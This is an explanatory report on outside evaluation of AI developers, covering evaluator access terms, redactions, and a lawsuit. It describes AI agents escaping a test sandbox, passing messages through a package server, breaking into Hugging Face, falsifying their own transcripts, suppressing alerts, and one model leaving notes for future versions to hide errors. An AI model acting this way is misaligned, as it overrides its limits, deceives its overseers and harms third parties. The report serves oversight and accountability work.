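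The monitor also depends partly on a chain of thought that is becoming less informative. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, and in one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write less. OpenAI points out that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it pushed the model to hide, and that many highly destructive actions would be obvious without the reasoning. That is less reassuring about subtly bad research, which would be harder to notice than a deleted database.

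A developer can also study real use without publishing anybody's conversations. Chan suggests that developers regularly report how well their released models follow each part of the spec while protecting privacy, perhaps on a live dashboard. For example, an automated judge could read conversations with the names removed, and the developer would publish only the totals.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's past coding tasks to predict a new model's behaviour before release. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model produce that turn with simulated tools. A judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The method is fairly realistic, and it found behaviour an invented test might have missed, such as Astra using a service's secret key to read messages without asking.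 Its main weakness is that OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers, and the company treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use. Because there were only 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, false alarms could also make up a large share of them.

Incident reports give details that totals leave out. Chan wants each report to describe the severity of the failure, the investigation, the fix and any changes made to prevent a repeat, and wants all of a company's reports collected in one place. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update covers nearly all of this, and AISI was similarly frank about its own mistakes. Such reports explain how a failure happened but can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. Public registers also vary in quality. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has an AI-generated entry for the launch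 of GPT-6 Astra itself (OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026)), so the number of entries is not the number of failures.

All these remedies rely mostly on what the developer chooses to disclose. But outsiders can check for themselves by asking the same questions through the public app at regular intervals. Suppose a tester samples 200 conversations a day and normally finds violations in 2% of them, or about four. If an update raises the rate to 10%, the tester will find about 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. This needn't cost much, judging by what Ahmed and colleagues spent on SpecEval.

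How often testers need to sample a deployed system depends on how long faults last. Grok's faulty update lasted 16 hours. One test at a random time each week would have had about a 10% chance of falling within that period, and one at a random time each day about a 67% chance. The GPT-4o update was in full use for about three days, so a daily test would have caught the fault if it measured flattery.

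Test questions should also resemble the ones people ask. In June 2026 AISI introduced RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit they are AI when asked. The institute based it on how real users ask this, and covered five languages in both speech and text. A tester who ran it daily on products built on Claude would soon find out if a shop's new instructions had made its chatbot claim to be human.

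## What access, pay and publication rights testers get

A tester who samples ChatGPT every day may notice when its behaviour changes, but usually needs OpenAI's records and staff to find out why. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that AI developers bring outside evaluators into their offices, and Anthropic promised to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise that day. NPR reports that he offered evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

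Neither promise settled what evaluators could read, whom they could question or what they could publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, if a company found a much cheaper way to train models, the method would interest both its rivals and anyone trying to estimate how soon more dangerous models will arrive.

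On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

### The terms compared

The table compares the two most detailed agreements with a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, before either chief executive made his pledge.

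| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Summer pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents |
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Two people for three weeks |
| Systems seen | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, code, training data, training records and monitoring systems | Internal code and documentation |
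| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | Some technical staff |
| Payment | METR takes no fee | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | METR takes no fee |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential material, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Sensitive information |
| Publication | METR's own findings, with no veto | Two reports | A broad summary; the 61-page report stayed private |
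| Disputes | METR can publicly challenge a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Testers could not disclose redactions |

The later agreements clearly improve on the summer pilot. In the pilot, the two researchers had an escort on the premises and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told them it had since patched those that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. They couldn't tell readers what OpenAI had removed from the published summary.

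Developers have some reason to worry about leaks, since METR works with several competing companies. METR's *Updates* discloses that in 2026 attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Making evaluators work on company laptops is a reasonable response to this risk, and it doesn't limit what they can conclude. A ban on mentioning redactions is much harder to justify, because an evaluator can say that something is missing without revealing what it was.

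### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic gave the six METR employees work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. It also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These conversations may matter more than the laptops, because the METR employees could read hundreds of documents without learning, for example, that a team had abandoned a test halfway through.

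METR still has less access than some Anthropic employees. Anthropic withholds customer data and legally privileged documents, which protects its customers and its legal position. It also withholds its models' architecture (how their parts fit together), which is a more serious gap because design changes can affect safety. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor. METR might be able to detect such a change only through its effects.

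Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and much greater access. METR is in the top tier, and no other evaluator has its terms.

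SecureBio is at the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Careless detail about biology could help an attacker, but Anthropic could redact it, as it does at the middle tier. Requiring approval for the whole review also lets the company suppress the verdict. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

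Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Krell thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the internal reports, and that Anthropic should bring in more evaluators as its models become more capable.

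Krell doesn't say how many people would be enough, but his objection is sound. Six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly, and finding no problems there is little evidence about the rest of the company. Anthropic also chose to admit METR, whereas a bank can't turn its examiners away.

### What OpenAI's assessors will do

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate task. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes much of the company's announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

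METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, in which the company trained a model by rewarding successful results. It will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI limited this phase to a single run, but METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change them as it learns more. It can query checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), read records of what the model did, and see what the monitors recorded. This freedom lets METR follow up on something odd, which a tester with a fixed list of questions has little chance to do. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

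Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Apollo's task is more closely defined. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Demanding evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
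- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI has reported some evidence of this kind of behaviour. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If runs containing such instructions earned high rewards, training would have made the model more likely to write them. Apollo can look for this pattern because it will see both the rewards and the available reasoning.

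The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a search that finds no subversion attempts is much less reassuring if the model can plan them without leaving detectable reasoning. The fourth claim may be the hardest to establish, since OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can do more than Sol without writing any reasoning.

Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it would make OpenAI look bad. Apollo can't inspect material it hasn't received, so it will often have to trust OpenAI's stated reason for withholding it.

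### Talking to employees

Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week to save computing power. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo can report it. If the records are unclear, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

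The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and a safety report shouldn't rely on gossip, but it lets the company under investigation decide whether to confirm an employee's account. Asking for an attestation may also reveal what an employee told Apollo, and because the list of approved employees is short, OpenAI could probably guess who it was. An engineer who realised this might say less. The private interviews METR proposed in October would protect employees better, especially if evaluators could publish unconfirmed accounts labelled as such.

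Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the approved list, and that they have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

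Ahmad's claim is plausible, particularly for METR's work on the training run. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because an employee can normally ask a colleague a question without getting approval first. Mowshowitz similarly doesn't think the terms meet Altman's pledge, though he is glad that OpenAI voluntarily brought in credible assessors. He points out that OpenAI's announcement mentions its commitments under the White House Accord but not the pledge. The Accord requires only that a company work with an outside auditor or evaluator, so the pilots could satisfy it without meeting the pledge.

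### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, investigate on its premises. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the results. The investigation was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because of limitations in the data, so they had six days in all.

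The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Six days would not be enough to complete all the steps. Investigators would need to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause.

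OpenAI also restricted what the researchers could examine. Its agents had hacked multiple systems over two months, but OpenAI limited the review to the week in which they attacked Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in less depth. The researchers also couldn't query the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own staff couldn't use it either.

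There were far too many records for three people to read, so they relied on AI models to analyse them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. Wijk said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, and called the analysis "very credulous".

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. One model's analysis of the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second model review the case, and its review said the first analysis might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

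The researchers caught this mistake, but they can't know how many others they missed. Their report is therefore better evidence of the actions it describes than of how often such actions occurred. Investigators could miss fewer mistakes by using models from another developer and having people read a random sample of the transcripts, including ones that no model flagged. Both steps take time, which the researchers lacked.

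Even so, the 91-page report was the most comprehensive account of the attack so far. Wijk and colleagues also handled redactions well by stating at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The summer pilot overlapped with this investigation, but its terms did not allow such a statement.

### Redacting the evidence

An evaluator with good access may still be unable to show the public what it found. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in a project that was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. Anthropic provided data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from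 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Access improved this estimate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 because it could include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also examined informal Slack polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated these as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company as much.

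But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal. For example, METR said it saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but wasn't confident in this conclusion. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't assess the conclusion themselves.

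Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing exactly what was causing the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster.

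The safety argument for the redactions is strong, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had a commercial reason to hide the same evidence. Readers can't tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction. An official with no stake in the company could compare the redacted and full versions, as the FRONTIER Act would allow for its mandatory assessments.

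Cotra, who described the investigators as her colleagues, said after reading the report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If Anthropic disagrees with her, the redactions mean outsiders will have to judge the dispute without much of the evidence.

The October agreement could lead to more informative reports, because it limits redactions to narrowly defined categories, which UA.News says include customer data, legally privileged information and architecture. It isn't clear whether the causes of a research speed-up would fall into these categories. If they don't, METR should be able to publish much more of its evidence next time.

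### Google, Meta and xAI

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its public report.

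This exercise let METR compare several competitors using broadly similar information, which is an advantage over embedding evaluators in a single company. METR also designed it to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a new model. The main weakness is that each company controlled the release of its own non-public information.

xAI has provided METR with access and tokens, which are the units of text that AI companies charge for, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Google, Meta and xAI have also signed the White House Accord, but it doesn't require them to give anyone an employee's access.

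### Who pays the tester

If a developer pays for its own assessment, the assessor has a reason to keep the developer happy. Financial auditors have the same problem, because the companies they audit pay them. But financial auditors work to standards that their clients didn't write, regulators can inspect their work, and a listed company cannot go without an audit. These rules have not prevented every bad audit, but voluntary AI assessments have less protection, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's report can choose another evaluator or stop using one.

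METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is more than any single company would pay into the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose.

METR accepts free access and tokens from the developers it assesses. It estimated that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense, which is about what Brundage and colleagues would expect a whole audit at their lowest assurance level to cost.

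Free tokens give evaluators less reason to favor a developer than a fee would, because evaluators can't spend them on salaries. The threat of losing access would influence them more. METR's home page lists 22 assessments, 19 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. American developers don't pay METR's staff, but METR could not have done most of these assessments without their cooperation.

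According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic says its evaluators must be independent, which rules out owning its shares or receiving funding from it. METR seems to meet this standard fairly easily. Faculty, which Anthropic is also bringing in, may be a harder case because it belongs to Accenture, a consultancy. Consultancies that help clients adopt AI have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers, and checking who pays for one assessment won't reveal that conflict.

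Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives, though he thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Turning OpenAI down is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason not to antagonise a company that might make it another large offer.

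A pooled fund would most help assessors that need fees. It would do less for METR, which already works without fees but still needs an invitation.

Charitable funding can also affect which subjects testers study. METR plans to spend its new money on autonomous capabilities, self-improving AI, monitoring, risk assessments and incidents. These subjects are important, but they leave out most of the behaviour covered by a spec that users encounter, such as whether a chatbot flatters them.

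### Training and internal use

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. That is a sensible place to start, because outsiders can test ChatGPT but can't see a training run, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a public product. But this focus means the assessments will provide relatively little evidence about whether deployed systems follow their specs.

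It also takes an inside investigator to check some promises about the public product, such as OpenAI's promise not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. The tasks OpenAI has announced for its four assessors don't include checking this promise.

METR's broader remit at Anthropic might allow it to test how well Claude follows its constitution, but METR cannot see customer data, so it can't do so by reading real conversations. Faculty's planned tests will also cover whether models behave as intended, which could include how well Claude follows the constitution.

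METR could check Anthropic's own measurements without seeing any customer's chats. If Anthropic used an automated judge to count violations in customers' conversations, METR could inspect the judge's instructions, test it on invented conversations with known violations, and check that Anthropic's software had sampled real conversations fairly. Anthropic could then publish violation rates that an outsider had verified.

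## What each party can do when a model breaks its policy

Only the developer can change a commercial model directly. Everyone else has to persuade the developer, compel it or stop using its product. If METR found that Claude broke a rule in 2% of customers' conversations, for example, METR could publish the figure and a judge could order Anthropic to fix the problem, but Claude would go on breaking the rule until Anthropic changed the model or the software around it.

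The times in this table are rough.

| Party | Levers | Speed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop a run; change the system prompt; add a filter; restrict access; restore an older version; retrain; withhold a release | Hours for a prompt, about a day for a rollback, weeks or months for retraining | It has to notice the problem and accept the cost; it can't recall model weights it has published |
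| Deployer | Rewrite its instructions; take away the model's tools; change supplier | Minutes for instructions, often months for a new supplier | It usually can't repair the underlying model, and rival models may have the same fault |
| External evaluator | Publish; report privately; decline to endorse | Immediately, or after an agreed delay | Somebody else has to act; a contract may restrict publication |
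| Regulator | Demand records; negotiate; sue or fine; in some places restrict a model | Days for a warning letter, months for an investigation | It needs evidence and a law that covers the failure |
| Court | Compel disclosure; order changes; impose penalties | Often years | It acts only when somebody sues, and the loser can appeal |

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI used two of the quicker fixes, first changing the system prompt and then restoring the previous version. Retraining can remove the cause of a fault, but it can also introduce new ones, as it did in this update.

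Withholding a model is simpler, because no customer depends on it yet. According to a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on its own tests even when that means giving up a planned launch. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the pass mark and made the decision. Seven weeks later it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Only someone with comparable results for both models could tell whether the newer one behaved better or OpenAI had accepted more risk.

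A deployer can also move fast. A shop can rewrite its chatbot's instructions in a morning, and a business that distrusts an agent's judgement can stop it from deleting files or spending money. Changing supplier depends on having a suitable alternative. When Hugging Face began analysing the July 2026 attack on its systems, the safety guardrails on the frontier models it tried blocked work on malware, so its staff turned to GLM, a Chinese model, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. They could switch during an emergency because they needed help with only one job, but a hospital that had spent a year checking a note-drafting tool built on one model could not switch that quickly.

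Testers cannot change a model themselves. Their weakest option is to decline to endorse it, because developers can release a model without an endorsement. Apollo Research declined to vouch for GPT-6 Astra's alignment on the strength of its tests, and OpenAI still released the model. Reporting problems privately to the developer has worked better. The CAISI team that hijacked ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 told OpenAI how the attack worked, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. The conditions were favourable, since the finding was specific, OpenAI could reproduce it, and OpenAI had invited the test.

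Regulators can get results without using their formal powers. In early September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about "serious concerns" with ChatGPT's safety, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. Both officials were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and could have delayed or perhaps stopped it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). That week they met OpenAI's lawyers, and OpenAI announced parental controls. Nobody outside the company can say how much the meeting, the lawsuit or OpenAI's existing plans contributed to the controls. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not specify a remedy, telling the newspaper, "We leave it to them for the how." Later that month he said he was "encouraged"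 by OpenAI's response (Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)).

Bonta approved the restructuring that year and obtained a binding agreement on security. Among other things, the agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. After approving the restructuring, he could no longer use his approval as leverage over the company.

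### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test whether GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release could find and exploit flaws in software. To measure what the models could do, its staff left out the filters and instructions used in the public products. They also cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. But the agents could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and get online.

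Until October 2026, nobody could override the Model Spec's rule on controlling side effects, though it is debatable whether a document written mainly for products covers an unfinished research model. According to the complaint California later filed, OpenAI had also assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and with constant oversight.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. According to its *Incident Technical Report*, an agent left its first note on the server on 12 May, asking others for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but OpenAI reports that the people on call advised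 that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents' traffic knocked the server out on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The company repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back online within about a day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

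Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Its agents were still running, by then on OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July another alarm went off, and this time staff stopped the active ExploitGym runs. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in and that its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI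 publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

Hugging Face's announcement is therefore a documented case of an outside finding that didn't prompt the developer to act. It was accurate and public, and OpenAI knew of it within a day, but the agents continued until a separate alarm went off inside OpenAI. Hugging Face could describe the attacker but couldn't identify it, so nobody at OpenAI knew they needed to respond. The evidence became useful only when the two companies compared credentials.

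The more troubling failure was in June. OpenAI had more power to act than any other party, and staff who could have recommended using it had looked at some of the relevant evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the message board. That is believable, since a port scan and a few odd file names would look minor to someone who didn't know about the messages in May. It also means that OpenAI could have had every technical safeguard and still missed the attack, because the team that first saw the problem and the people who could stop it did not share what they knew.

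### What OpenAI stopped and what it changed

On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created, and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff believed they had shut down every job involving that family of research models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. Staff found and shut down one more version on 29 July, so even the developer, with full control of its own computers, needed ten days from the alarm to find every copy.

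In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the company called the attack a "warning shot". It had paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It also made longer-lasting changes:

- Automated monitors must now read the chain of thought in every training run or evaluation that uses tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
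- When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- New training rewards agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible.

The 30-minute rule is the best of these because staff now need a reason to let a run continue, instead of a reason to stop it, which was the requirement that failed in June.

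The third change deals with a likely cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An agent with a task it could not solve and a very large reasoning budget had plenty of time to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the claim is less reassuring about how they would handle a new attack. The company also reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it gave them ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is good news for ChatGPT's users, but less reassuring about research models,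 which OpenAI deliberately tests without those protections.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What outsiders could establish

Hugging Face could establish what happened on its own servers. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. However, Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning or the instructions OpenAI had given them.

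The METR and Redwood researchers whom OpenAI admitted for six days could see both, and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Many already had the answer, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they looked for ways to disguise their method. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent succeeded at least once in making the record show a different command from the one it ran.

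If agents were only stealing answers, OpenAI could largely solve the problem by hiding the answers better. But hiding the answers would not be enough when agents also falsify their own transcripts, because that undermines the records that monitors and investigators rely on.

OpenAI excluded its own investigation and its planned fixes from the researchers' remit, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. No outsider has therefore publicly verified that the new safeguards work. Wijk and colleagues also depended on an invitation, unlike an accident investigator with a legal right of entry. They admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

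State officials had that kind of legal power but less information. A coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI after the attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's statement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", though OpenAI says the model that drove the attack was for internal research only. This small error could matter because different laws may apply to a faulty product and a badly contained experiment.

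### California's complaint

Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI that autumn and sued the company on 16 November. Reuters describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announces the suit and argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

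The state brings two claims, both under general laws much older than the AI industry. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to cheat anyone or that anyone lost money by believing them. A company's safety page can therefore be used as evidence, just as an advertisement can.

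In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Department of Justice cites OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their protections for testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. If the state can prove this, the assurances were misleading when OpenAI made or repeated them.

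OpenAI has already published some of the facts the state needs, including that it let the June run continue and that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests. An assurance OpenAI gave after its staff saw forbidden internet access in late May is much easier to challenge than one from a year earlier, when OpenAI could reasonably have believed that its sandboxes worked. OpenAI can also point out that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. The allegation about internal policies may be the strongest if the documents support it, because a court could compare a written rule with a record of what staff did.

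The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Because this claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, a developer that had never published a safety policy could face it too.

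Weighing harm against social value will be difficult, because OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it, and a developer that stopped testing would know less about its products. The state will have a stronger case if it challenges how OpenAI ran the test, because OpenAI has since shown that it can isolate and monitor such tests more strictly.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and make its development and testing safe. He also wants it to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500),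 a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted a violation for every Californian who saw a misleading statement, and a million people saw one, each company would owe $2.5 billion. An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than a penalty of either size, but a judge would need technical help to write one that was neither vague nor quickly out of date.

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but not all were if the state is right that agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

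The lawsuit also shows the limits of a regulator's power to demand information. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (also reported in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, METR's unpaid researchers saw far more of the evidence in six days than the state's attorney general obtained in weeks, because OpenAI wanted them there. Now that the state has sued, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records and penalise it for refusing.

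OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general.

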